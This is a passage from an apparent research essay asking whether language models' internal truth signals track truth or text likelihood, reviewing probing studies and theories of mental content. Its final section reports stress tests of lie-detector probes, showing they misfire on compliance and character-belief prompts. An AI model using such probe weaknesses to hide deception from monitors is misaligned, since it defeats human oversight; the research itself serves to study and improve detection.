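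Both results fit the hypothesis, and truth signals also shift with context in other experiments. But the false statements also paired people with languages that texts rarely pair them with. After two such statements, a good predictor should predict a third unlikely language whether or not it represents anything as false. A stricter test would have followed false statements about chemistry with a question about languages, because an unusual pattern in one subject is less likely to explain a change in the other.

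### Frequency and truth in the artificial world

The artificial world has no popular falsehoods because its errors are random. Even when half of all texts are false (ρ = 0.5), with 512 attributes, the correct one follows its subject about 50% of the time and each wrong one about 0.1%. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their setup is the attribute that is frequent for a given subject.

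The circuit compares the text with what the model has memorised from other texts. If most of the corpus named Sydney as Australia's capital, the model would recall "Sydney" and detect a mismatch when it read "Canberra". A defender of the text-only view can therefore accept all the results on the artificial texts and say that T marks whether a text pairs subjects with their usual attributes. But the circuit counts against Shanahan's inference from the training task to the internal mechanism, because a model trained only to predict the next word developed a mechanism that separated true statements from false ones, in a world where the two differed only in how often they appeared in texts.

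### Events that did not happen

The hypothesis also depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in documents in which annotators had labelled events. They kept only the events with a definite label, which they called "certain-true" or "certain-false", and about 2.1% of these were certain-false. Two events from the same document were both certain-false with probability 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if the labels were independent. The researchers took this as evidence that false assertions cluster.

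The labels come from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators were asked whether each event happened according to the text, without using outside knowledge. The label that Ravfogel and colleagues renamed "certain-false" means that the event certainly did not happen or will not happen. It does not mean that the text makes a false assertion. For example, one sentence describes a driver who applied the brakes and reversed the engine but "was unable to stop in time". The stopping gets the label because it did not happen, even though the sentence can be entirely true.

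The documents are the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) selected them for *MAVEN* because they describe major events, and nearly a third are about military conflicts. An accurate article about a failed siege will naturally mention several things that did not happen. Some of the clustering may also come from the labelling, because Li and colleagues gave annotators a rule that extends an event's label to the events listed as its preconditions.

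The clustering would also be weak evidence for a large reward even if the labels meant what Ravfogel and colleagues took them to mean. By their figures, knowing the label of one event would save about 0.0003 bits in predicting the label of another, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always matched. This understates what a predictor could gain, because a long document full of errors would offer more information than a single pair. Falsehoods plausibly still cluster in real text, since conspiracy websites contain far more of them than encyclopedias do. Measuring how strongly they cluster would require fact-checked claims grouped by page or author.

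### Truthful personas

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an earlier, possible explanation for such clustering. It proposes that writers who tend to be truthful share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a "truthful persona", infer from a text whether its writer belongs to the group, and continue the text accordingly. No single source has to be right about everything, and sources on different subjects, such as a health agency and a geography textbook, can belong to the same persona.

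Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, with the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. A probe of the model's activations after the question, but before any answer, predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%. The probe must have relied on something in the question, and they suggest it was the question's style or a false assumption in it.

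Fine-tuning gave stronger evidence. Alpaca was trained on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested on the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before the training and 74% after it, while human raters rated 32% truthful before and 58% after. Training on false answers lowered the automated score to 10%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality cannot teach a model the difference between weather and climate, so the training must have changed something more general. Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, because training on the same amount of ordinary trivia or web search questions did not raise the score.

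However, a model could also improve on TruthfulQA by becoming more inclined to contradict the question, without adopting a persona. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, and as Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

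To control which sources in the training data were truthful, they also trained small models on made-up arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false interpretation. For example, the true one might be addition, so that applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5, and the false one subtraction, which gives 1. Each equation began with the name of the agent that produced it. In one version of the data, some agents used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator and others at most 20% of the time, so the truthful agents formed a group. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no such group.

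The researchers then introduced agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and tested the model's predictions for the fourth. When the training data included a group of truthful agents, the model predicted true answers for a new agent that had been truthful so far and false answers for one that had not. Without such a group, it predicted false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator. Probes showed that the models trained with a truthful group had computed both the true and the false answer, whichever agent the equation belonged to. These models could therefore output either answer, depending on what kind of agent they had inferred.

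In this world, unlike Ravfogel and colleagues' world, truth does not have to be more frequent than falsehood. But Joshi and colleagues decided at random which interpretation of each operator to call true. Swapping the labels would have made the truthful agents untruthful and vice versa, without changing any of the equations. The model could learn that there were two groups whose members agreed with one another, but it could not learn from the equations which group was right. For real text, they define truthful text as consistent with facts that most experts agree on, so under their definition a persona that contradicts the experts cannot be truthful.

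### Careful writers and a popular falsehood

Real text may contain more clues about which group is right. Accurate writers describe the same world, so they tend to agree on many topics, while inaccurate writers often make different mistakes. A predictor could use agreement on ordinary questions to identify the reliable writers, then predict that they will reject a falsehood that most people accept.

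Suppose that 20% of writers are careful and 80% are casual. On ordinary questions, careful writers give the right answer 95% of the time and casual writers 60% of the time, and the wrong answers vary. The right answer then makes up 67% of all answers, so a predictor can learn it from frequency. But suppose that 80% of casual writers and only 5% of careful ones say that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. This falsehood then makes up 65% of the answers to that question, so a model that recalled the most frequent answer would get it wrong.

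A predictor can instead look at what else a text contains. By Bayes' rule, after n right answers to ordinary questions the odds that the writer is careful are

(0.2 × 0.95ⁿ) : (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ).

After ten right answers, the probability that the writer is careful is 0.96, and the predictor should assign the falsehood about the Great Wall a probability of only 0.08. If the writer then denies that the wall is visible, the loss is 0.12 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for a predictor that did not use the earlier answers. Training therefore rewards a predictor for keeping track of how reliable a writer is, and for representing an answer that differs from the popular one.

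The result is different if careful writers share the error, as they did when medical textbooks blamed stomach ulcers on stress. Suppose 95% of careful writers and 80% of casual ones gave that explanation, and everything else is the same:

| Right answers so far | Probability that the writer is careful | Predicted probability of the Great Wall falsehood | Predicted probability of the ulcer falsehood |
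|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

A writer's better record makes the falsehood about the Great Wall less likely but the one about ulcers more likely, so a predictor that assigned high probability to reliable writers naming the true cause of ulcers would have a higher loss. The method also requires shared errors to be uncommon. If casual writers agreed on the same wrong answer to most questions, a predictor that used the most common answers to identify careful writers would pick out the casual ones instead.

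In both cases, training rewards predicting the answer given by writers with a good record, which is true about the Great Wall and false about ulcers. Representing the real cause of ulcers would lower the loss only on other kinds of text, such as case reports of patients whose ulcers healed after taking antibiotics.

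## What makes an internal state about truth and not about likelihood

Correlation with truth is not enough to make an internal state about truth. A model that learns which writers are usually accurate could develop a state that is high for most true statements and low for most false ones. Since true statements also tend to be more probable as text, the same state would carry information about likelihood. Suppose half the statements in a collection are true, half are probable, and truth and probability agree for 90% of them. A state that matches truth perfectly then carries 1 bit of information about truth and 0.53 bits about likelihood, while a state that matches likelihood perfectly still carries 0.53 bits about truth.

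### Information and use

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

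A probe can establish information. The information that an activation vector h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows h. A probe's expected log loss is never below H(Z | h), so a low loss shows that little uncertainty remains. Truth states and likelihood states both pass this test, often for both properties.

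Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to explain why information is not enough for belief. Someone forecasts share prices solely by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is systematically wrong. If the uncle is right 10% of the time, the reversed forecasts are right 90% of the time. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions but are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his original predictions. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate answers that do not affect the model's output.

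To test whether a system uses the information h carries about a property, Harding proposes changing h so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties give the same readings. If the system does use the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Erasing the information about singular and plural should bring both closer to 50%. A switch to "was" would not show that the model had used that information. The uncle fails this test, since erasing his opinions and leaving him to guess would raise his success rate from 10% to about 50%.

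The model uses a state that carries the probability of the next word, because the last layer turns its activations into that probability. It may not use the probability of a sentence it has already read, since predicting the next word does not require a record of how improbable the earlier ones were, although such a record could help to identify an unusual writer. Steering experiments provide some evidence that models use a truth signal. But if shifting that signal also shifts a signal for what sources say, either could have caused the change in output.

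### Correcting a state

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an input on which the system fails. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and probes indicate that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun improves the judgment, the original activations misrepresented it.

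The result of this test depends on what counts as an improvement. In the earlier example, 65% of answers contain the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Suppose that some state marks this claim as true, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.65, with an average loss of 0.93 bits. Correcting the state might lower that probability to 0.08 and raise the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.92. The average loss would then rise to 2.41 bits, so the model would be worse at predicting text but better at answering correctly. By this test, the state misrepresented the claim's truth if the task is to answer correctly, but not if it is to predict text.

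Harding stipulates the task, but points out that a model's task is harder to identify because pretraining and later tuning have different objectives. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a task in this way, and it does not require that misrepresentation be possible. Without that requirement, Harding's list would require only that a state carry information about a property and that the model use that information. One state can meet both conditions for truth and for likelihood at once.

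A likelihood state can also be wrong, if "likelihood" means how often writers give an answer. In the same example, a state that represented this frequency as 0.3 would produce an average loss of 1.31 bits, and correcting it to 0.65 would lower the loss to 0.93. If "likelihood" instead means the model's own text probability, a state that fully controls the output can't be wrong about it, because changing the state changes the output too. Only a state that later layers partly override could differ from the final probability.

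### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a degree. The right column below shows how each standard applies to a rival kind of representation, one that forecasts what a reliable source would say.

| Standard | What it requires | Would the forecast meet it? |
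|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct readings on claims the model should get right | Yes, since reliable sources also get these right |
| Coherence | Readings that obey the probability axioms, cover combinations of claims and survive rewording | Largely, if the source is consistent |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state that works across subjects | Yes, if one signal covers sources on every subject |
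| Use | A role in producing the output that is appropriate for a belief | Possibly |

An internal state's accuracy does little to show whether it represents truth or likelihood, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success. That explanation is weaker for a model that only predicts text. A model trained to predict 1970 medical textbooks succeeds by predicting the claim that stress causes ulcers, even though stress is not the main cause.

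A coherence test can rule out some forecasts of what a source will say. Suppose that exactly one of ten people committed a theft, and the predictor has a credence of 0.1 in each person's guilt. If a source answers a separate question about each person and is right 95% of the time, the forecast probability that it will call any given person guilty is 0.14. The ten forecasts add up to 1.4, while the credences add up to 1. Checking only claims against their negations would miss this, because the forecasts for each such pair do add up to 1. Forecasts for a source that always names exactly one culprit pass both checks.

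Text probabilities do worse on the rest of this standard because they change with wording. Herrmann and Levinstein want "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" to get the same reading. A forecast of the text can meet this requirement only if the model has a state that represents what the source would say, however it is worded.

Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since a signal that changed direction from subject to subject would be of little use on new claims. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. But a uniform signal could just as well be about sources as about truth.

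To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation, they imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. But a model that relied on what sources say about umbrellas would also switch to the newspaper.

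Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's misrepresentation condition as redundant, because a representation of truth can always assign a claim the wrong truth value. They are right once we have established that the state represents truth. But if the question is whether it represents truth or what people believe, we can't assume the possibility of error, because different cases count as errors under the two readings.

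### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty for theories that say a mental representation is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If the thought "cat" is about whatever causes it, then the thought is about cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because "cats or crumpled paper" is a disjunction.

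*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that p only if p is true, so a theory that equated representing with carrying information would rule out misrepresentation. Harding's statistical measure allows exceptions but does not determine which cases they are.

Suppose a state in a model marks each of the four claims below as true. For the claim about ulcers, the model was trained on text written before 1970.

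| Claim marked as true | If the state is about truth | If it is about what most people believe | If it is about what careful writers say | If it is about being true or widely believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Scandium has the atomic number 21 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
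| Stress causes most stomach ulcers | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

The lack of errors in the last column is no reason to prefer that reading. Anyone can remove an error by adding another "or" to what the state is said to represent, so if we always chose the reading with the fewest errors, no state would ever count as misrepresenting anything.

Another approach is to identify what a state is about by what causes it in good conditions. For example, a state is about cats if only cats cause it in good light. But for a language model, choosing which conditions count as good already requires deciding what the state is about. The state would be about truth if good conditions were texts that report the facts accurately, but about opinion if they were texts that report opinion accurately.

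### What training selected the state to track

Function-based theories use a state's function to explain how it can be wrong. On the usual version, a trait's function is whatever it did that past selection favoured. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart still has this function when it fails to pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking something even if it sometimes gets it wrong.

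Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory of this kind in 1984. For Millikan, the content of a representation depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. Snapping has fed frogs only when food was there, so on her account the frog's visual signal means that food is there. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau analyses a monkey's alarm call in the same way, treating the monkeys that hear it as the consumers. He takes a belief to be true if the action it leads to would satisfy the desire behind that action. A belief that leads a hungry person to go to the fridge is therefore about food being in the fridge.

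Many of these theories allow functions to come from learning, so training can take the place of natural selection. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, and a state can persist because it helped lower the loss. But not every state has such a history. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained their simplified model only on true texts, the truth direction was a by-product of how the model stored facts, much like the thumping of the heart.

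If a state did help, one reading is that training selected it for tracking text. Its consumers are the later layers, which use it to compute probabilities for words, and those probabilities lower the loss only if the text continues as predicted. If every text had named Sydney as Australia's capital, predicting "Sydney" would have lowered the loss just as well, whichever city was actually the capital. Text therefore has the same role here as food has for the frog. Papineau's rule gives a similar result if low loss takes the place of a satisfied desire.

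The other reading is that training selected the state for tracking the facts that explain text. Atlases, newspapers and letters agree that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is. A state that tracks this fact can help the model predict all of them, as well as kinds of text it has not seen before, so an explanation of the state's success has to mention the fact. On this reading, marking the Great Wall claim as true is an error, like a frog snapping at a pellet.

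But a frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, whereas marking the Great Wall claim as true can help a model predict most answers about it. The mark makes predictions worse only when careful writers answer, and before 1970 even careful writers would have repeated the error about ulcers. It is hard to call a state faulty when it does exactly what training rewarded. The reading is more plausible if the model marks the Great Wall claim as false and predicts the popular answer from separate information about the writer.

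The distinction between pumping and thumping does not settle whether a state is about truth or likelihood, because facts cause texts, so tracking facts helps lower the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with an antelope whose gene changes the shape of its haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake and lets it reach higher ground and richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, a state might track a fact by comparing a statement with stored texts, and predict the next word by tracking that fact.

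On Karen Neander's theory, what a signal is about depends on what the system responds to, not on who benefits. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so she takes its signal to be about something small, dark and moving. The signal has nearer causes too, such as light, but if the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the moving thing, she takes the signal to be about the thing. By the same rule, a language model's internal state would be about facts rather than the words in the prompt, provided that the model responds to the words as a means of responding to the facts. But tracking facts is itself a means of predicting the next words. On Neander's theory the state can't be about those words, because they are not among its causes, though they remain the stronger candidate on Millikan's theory.

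The disagreement also affects what experiments can show. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that produces a brain state in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill every morning to see something red. The mutation spread only because this kept them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks it means red, since the kimu would approach a red flag even if it were surrounded by snorf. An experiment that separates truth from likelihood is like the flag in that it shows what the state responds to, which on Millikan's theory need not be what the state is about.

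Later training can change what selection favours. If developers reward a model for writing programs that run correctly, the reward depends on how the programs behave, not only on what people write about them. Harding cites Mollo and Millière's suggestion that tuning gives models tasks that involve the world, which could help give their internal states content about the world. But when human raters provide the reward, it depends on what they accept.

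### If there is no determinate answer

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to solve the frog problem, says the consensus seems to be that none is convincing, and then offers its own. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan comments that neither informational nor function-based theories pick out content as precise as we usually assume. Harding likewise allows that if two properties go together in a language model's training data and no intervention can change one without the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

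In 2021, the philosopher Karl Bergman defended the view that some representations have indeterminate content, which he calls indeterminacy realism, and compared this indeterminacy with vagueness. A colour can lie between blue and green without definitely being either, but still definitely not be red. Similarly, an internal state could definitely not be about negation, and perhaps not about popular belief, while it remains indeterminate whether the state is about truth or about what careful sources say.

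A state that doesn't distinguish p from what real sources say would not vindicate the identity view, because the two can still be different things, just as flies and specks are different even if a frog can't tell them apart. Suppose a source is ideal and asserts p exactly when p is so. Then p and the source's assertion are related like having three angles and having three sides. Every closed figure with straight sides that has one has the other, and perhaps nothing could respond to one without responding to the other. The identity view is then safe, but we learn nothing from it about actual texts. With real sources, the relation is more like that between having a heart and having a kidney. Fodor assumed that every creature with a heart has a kidney too, but the two organs do different things, so selection could favour a response to one and not the other.

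The proxy view also needs a definite answer, since it holds that the state represents what trusted texts say and not what is true. Its practical warning doesn't need one, because if nothing in training favored a state that distinguishes truth from what trusted texts say, we have no reason to expect the state to match the truth where those texts are wrong. The lack of a definite answer also counts against a latent-variable view that claims the state is about truth alone.

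Bergman argues that indeterminacy in some representations need not spread to beliefs and desires. For a language model, much depends on its other states. A model must treat "experts accepted x" and "x" differently to predict sentences about past scientific errors well. If it had a separate state for each, and changing one affected its output differently from changing the other, we would have good reason to deny that its state for x is about expert acceptance. If one state served for both, a more accurate probe would not show which of them it was about.

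## Experiments that set truth against the probability of the text

A probe that detects only text probability can look like a truth probe as long as true statements are usually the more probable ones. Suppose a test consists of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, and the true one is more probable in 90% of them. A probe that always picks the more probable statement gets 90% of the pairs right. On new pairs in which the true statement is more probable only 10% of the time, that probe gets 10% right, while a probe that detects truth does as well as before. A decorrelation experiment is a test like this, using statements chosen to break the usual correlation between truth and another property the probe might be detecting.

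### Likely and unlikely endings

Marks and Tegmark ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They needed text that varied in probability but made no factual claims, so they had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt. They ended each of 10,000 passages with either the token the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. For example, a description of a market report on sweaters ends with the likely words "outlook for", while a programmer's question about installing Python ends with the unlikely word "together".

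Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely text endings from unlikely ones, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes were accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'", where truth and the log probability from LLaMA-2-70B correlate at r = 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent information relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

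The main fault in this control is that likelihood varies only at the last token, while the probability of a whole statement depends on every token, so the two measures can disagree. Suppose a model gives "Krasnodar" a log probability of −12 after "The city of", and "Russia" −0.2 at the end of the sentence. In a false sentence that places Paris in Brazil, suppose "Paris" gets −5 and "Brazil" −6. Ignoring the words the sentences share, the true one totals −12.2 and the false one −11, so the false sentence is more probable overall even though its last word is much less likely. A probe trained on likely and unlikely endings may have learned to detect a surprising last word, so the control doesn't rule out that a truth probe tracks the probability of the whole sentence.

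The ranking of the endings is also a rough measure of their probability. The 100th most likely token can be a reasonable continuation where many words would fit, but it is nearly impossible after "the United". The labels come from LLaMA-13B's ranking, while the probes are applied to LLaMA-2 models, which may rank the endings differently.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reused the dataset with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It trained probes on the likely and unlikely endings and tested them on true and false statements. The probes transferred better when they used "centroids" than when they used ordinary activations. Centroids are vectors meant to describe what one component of the network does to its input. The paper takes this result as confirmation that centroids capture the act of outputting a truthful statement. But a probe trained on likelihood can do well on any test where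 the true statements are also the likely ones, so the better transfer could equally mean that centroids represent likelihood more clearly.

### Negated statements

Researchers can use negation to write true statements that are improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, which would make the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in truth that log probability accounts for, which is about 40% for the city statements and 79% for the translations, so the translations are the stricter test.

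Training probes on negated city statements as well as ordinary ones raised their average accuracy on other datasets, largely because they did better on negated translations. A probe can't fit both kinds of city statement using text probability alone, because high-probability statements tend to be true in one half of the data and false in the other.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two bigger models, probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" statements were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* reports an accuracy of 0.97 for the published probes in both models, against 0.49 for a classifier that sees only the wording. This transfer is impressive because the two datasets share no subject matter. But truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the ordinary translations,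 so this result alone does not show whether the probes track truth or probability.

Training on "larger" statements alone worked much less well. On "smaller" statements, the resulting probes had an accuracy of 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 70-billion one. The wording-only classifier got every "smaller" statement wrong, as one would expect if it had learned which numbers come first in true "larger" statements, because reversing the comparison reverses the label. The 13-billion model's activations separated true from false along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, while the 70-billion model's activations separated them along a common direction.

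Marks and Tegmark suggest that mid-sized models may represent properties between wording and truth, such as whether two things are closely associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". This would explain why a probe trained on plain statements about cities could reverse its labels on negated ones. The failure would also be hard to distinguish from one caused by likelihood, because closely associated words tend to follow one another in text.

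The same uncertainty applies to the failures on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann found. Their probes scored 37–41% on negated scientific facts and 43–56%, depending on the layer, on negated statements about companies. Adding the original company statements and the negated facts to the training data raised accuracy on the negated company statements to only 57–63%. Levinstein and Herrmann did not compare the probes' scores with the probabilities of the sentences, so their results show only that the probes had learned something that negation disrupts, which may or may not be likelihood.

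### Moving activations along a likelihood direction

To test whether the models use what the probes read, Marks and Tegmark also intervened in the models' computation. They gave the model two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for it to label. For a false translation, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and for a true one they subtracted it. They then measured the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". If D⁻ is the average gap for false statements, D⁺ the one for true statements, and D* the gap for false statements after the change, the size of the effect is

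(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻).

An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. If the gap is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a change that raises the gap for false statements to 0.24 has an effect of 0.84 / 1.2, or 0.7. The table gives the effects for directions that join the averages of the two classes.

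| Training data for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" statements | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction learned from endings, which contains no information about which statements are true, made false statements pass for true almost as well as the one learned from number comparisons. It was much less effective at making true statements pass for false. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline and suggest that the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability on these translations may explain its success, which they list among their unanswered questions. They ran the interventions only on ordinary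 translations. The same experiment would have been much more informative on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, because a direction for text probability should push the labels the wrong way there and a direction for truth should not.

### Likelihood of the whole statement

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured likelihood over the whole statement. They used perplexity, which turns the average log loss per token back into an ordinary number:

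perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. "I want English food", with a total log loss of 10.4 over five predictions in the restaurant example, has a perplexity of about 8. Dividing by N removes most of the penalty that longer statements pay when one simply multiplies probabilities.

Haller and colleagues made statements less probable with typing errors, negation, unusual word order and machine translation into French and Spanish, and tested ten models from four families on them. They trained and tested new probes on each altered dataset, so a low score could not be due to a probe being trained on a different kind of sentence. They also measured P(True), which is the probability a model gives to "true" divided by the total it gives to "true" and "false" when a prompt asks about the statement. On the original versions of simple statements,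 a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) each reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

All three scores fell as average perplexity rose. On the simple statements, the slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The non-linear probe's score fell fastest on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where the slope was −1.76. The decline persisted among the exam questions that the model answered correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain all of it.

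Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are tied to the surface form of familiar text. Their experiment shows that true and false statements are harder to tell apart in improbable text, but it doesn't set truth against likelihood, because the alterations made both kinds of statement improbable. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation, since a typing error in a city's name can hide which city the statement is about.

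### A quiz that rewards wrong answers

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. All three models have had further training as assistants. The probes differed mainly in their training data. For each of three rival properties, the researchers built a dataset on which the property runs against truth.

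The likelihood set consists of quizzes in which wrong answers earn a point. Each round gives a question, such as "Is 11 a prime number?", and its correct answer. In the published example, the assistant has answered nearly all of the first sixteen rounds wrongly, earning a point each time. The researchers then insert either the right or the wrong answer to the next question and record the probe's score. When they measured the likelihoods, the wrong answer was more probable in all 100 pairs. Its average log-likelihood was −0.001, close to certainty, compared with −4.38 for the right answer.

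This reversal is far cleaner than the one negation produces, and it concerns the inserted answer as a whole. But the prompt states the correct answer just before each response, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the response matches it. The wrong answer also earns the point in the game, so a probe that fails may be tracking which answer earns the point rather than how probable the answer is.

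The second set has 200 examples and concerns the belief of a character the model is playing. One prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that her belief is not an instruction and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The researchers insert either 42 or 13 as the answer. A probe that follows the character's belief scores 13 as true.

The third set has 400 examples in which the correct answer violates the prompt's instructions and the wrong answer follows them. For example, a prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The researchers report no likelihoods for this set, and either answer could be more probable. If the model gives the wrong kind of bracket a probability of 0.0001 and the wrong sum a probability of 0.00001, "(13)" is about ten times as probable as "[11]". If the two values are swapped, "[11]"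 is about ten times as probable as "(13)". Poor scores on this set are therefore not evidence that a probe measures likelihood.

The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every wrong answer above every correct one.

| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
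| The same statements in a chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
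| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the likelihood set, the probes trained on plain statements did almost perfectly, as did the one that reads the reply to "Did you lie?". The two trained on instructions about honesty did worst. Their training examples were all true facts, half preceded by an instruction to be honest and half by an instruction to be untruthful or dishonest, so these probes had no false statements to learn from.

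Compliance misled the probes far more. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, the exception being the one that got every comparison wrong on Nora's set. So a probe trained on true and false statements could resist likelihood almost completely and still rank a wrong answer in the right brackets above a correct answer.

The scores for other models follow a different pattern, even for probes trained in the same way, so a result for one model is a poor guide to what a probe trained in the same way will detect in another. On the likelihood set, the probe trained on plain statements scored 0.982 for Llama and 0.956 for Gemma 3, but only 0.592 for Gemma 4. The probe trained on instructions to be honest or untruthful scored 0.588, 0.870 and 0.302 respectively. On the set about a character's belief, the probe trained on chat-formatted statements scored 0.791 for Llama, 0.000 for Gemma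 3 and 1.000 for Gemma 4. The failure on compliance was less general on the Gemma models. Two earlier probes scored above chance on Gemma 3 and five did on Gemma 4, though two of those five did so only slightly.

### Removing the confounds from the training data

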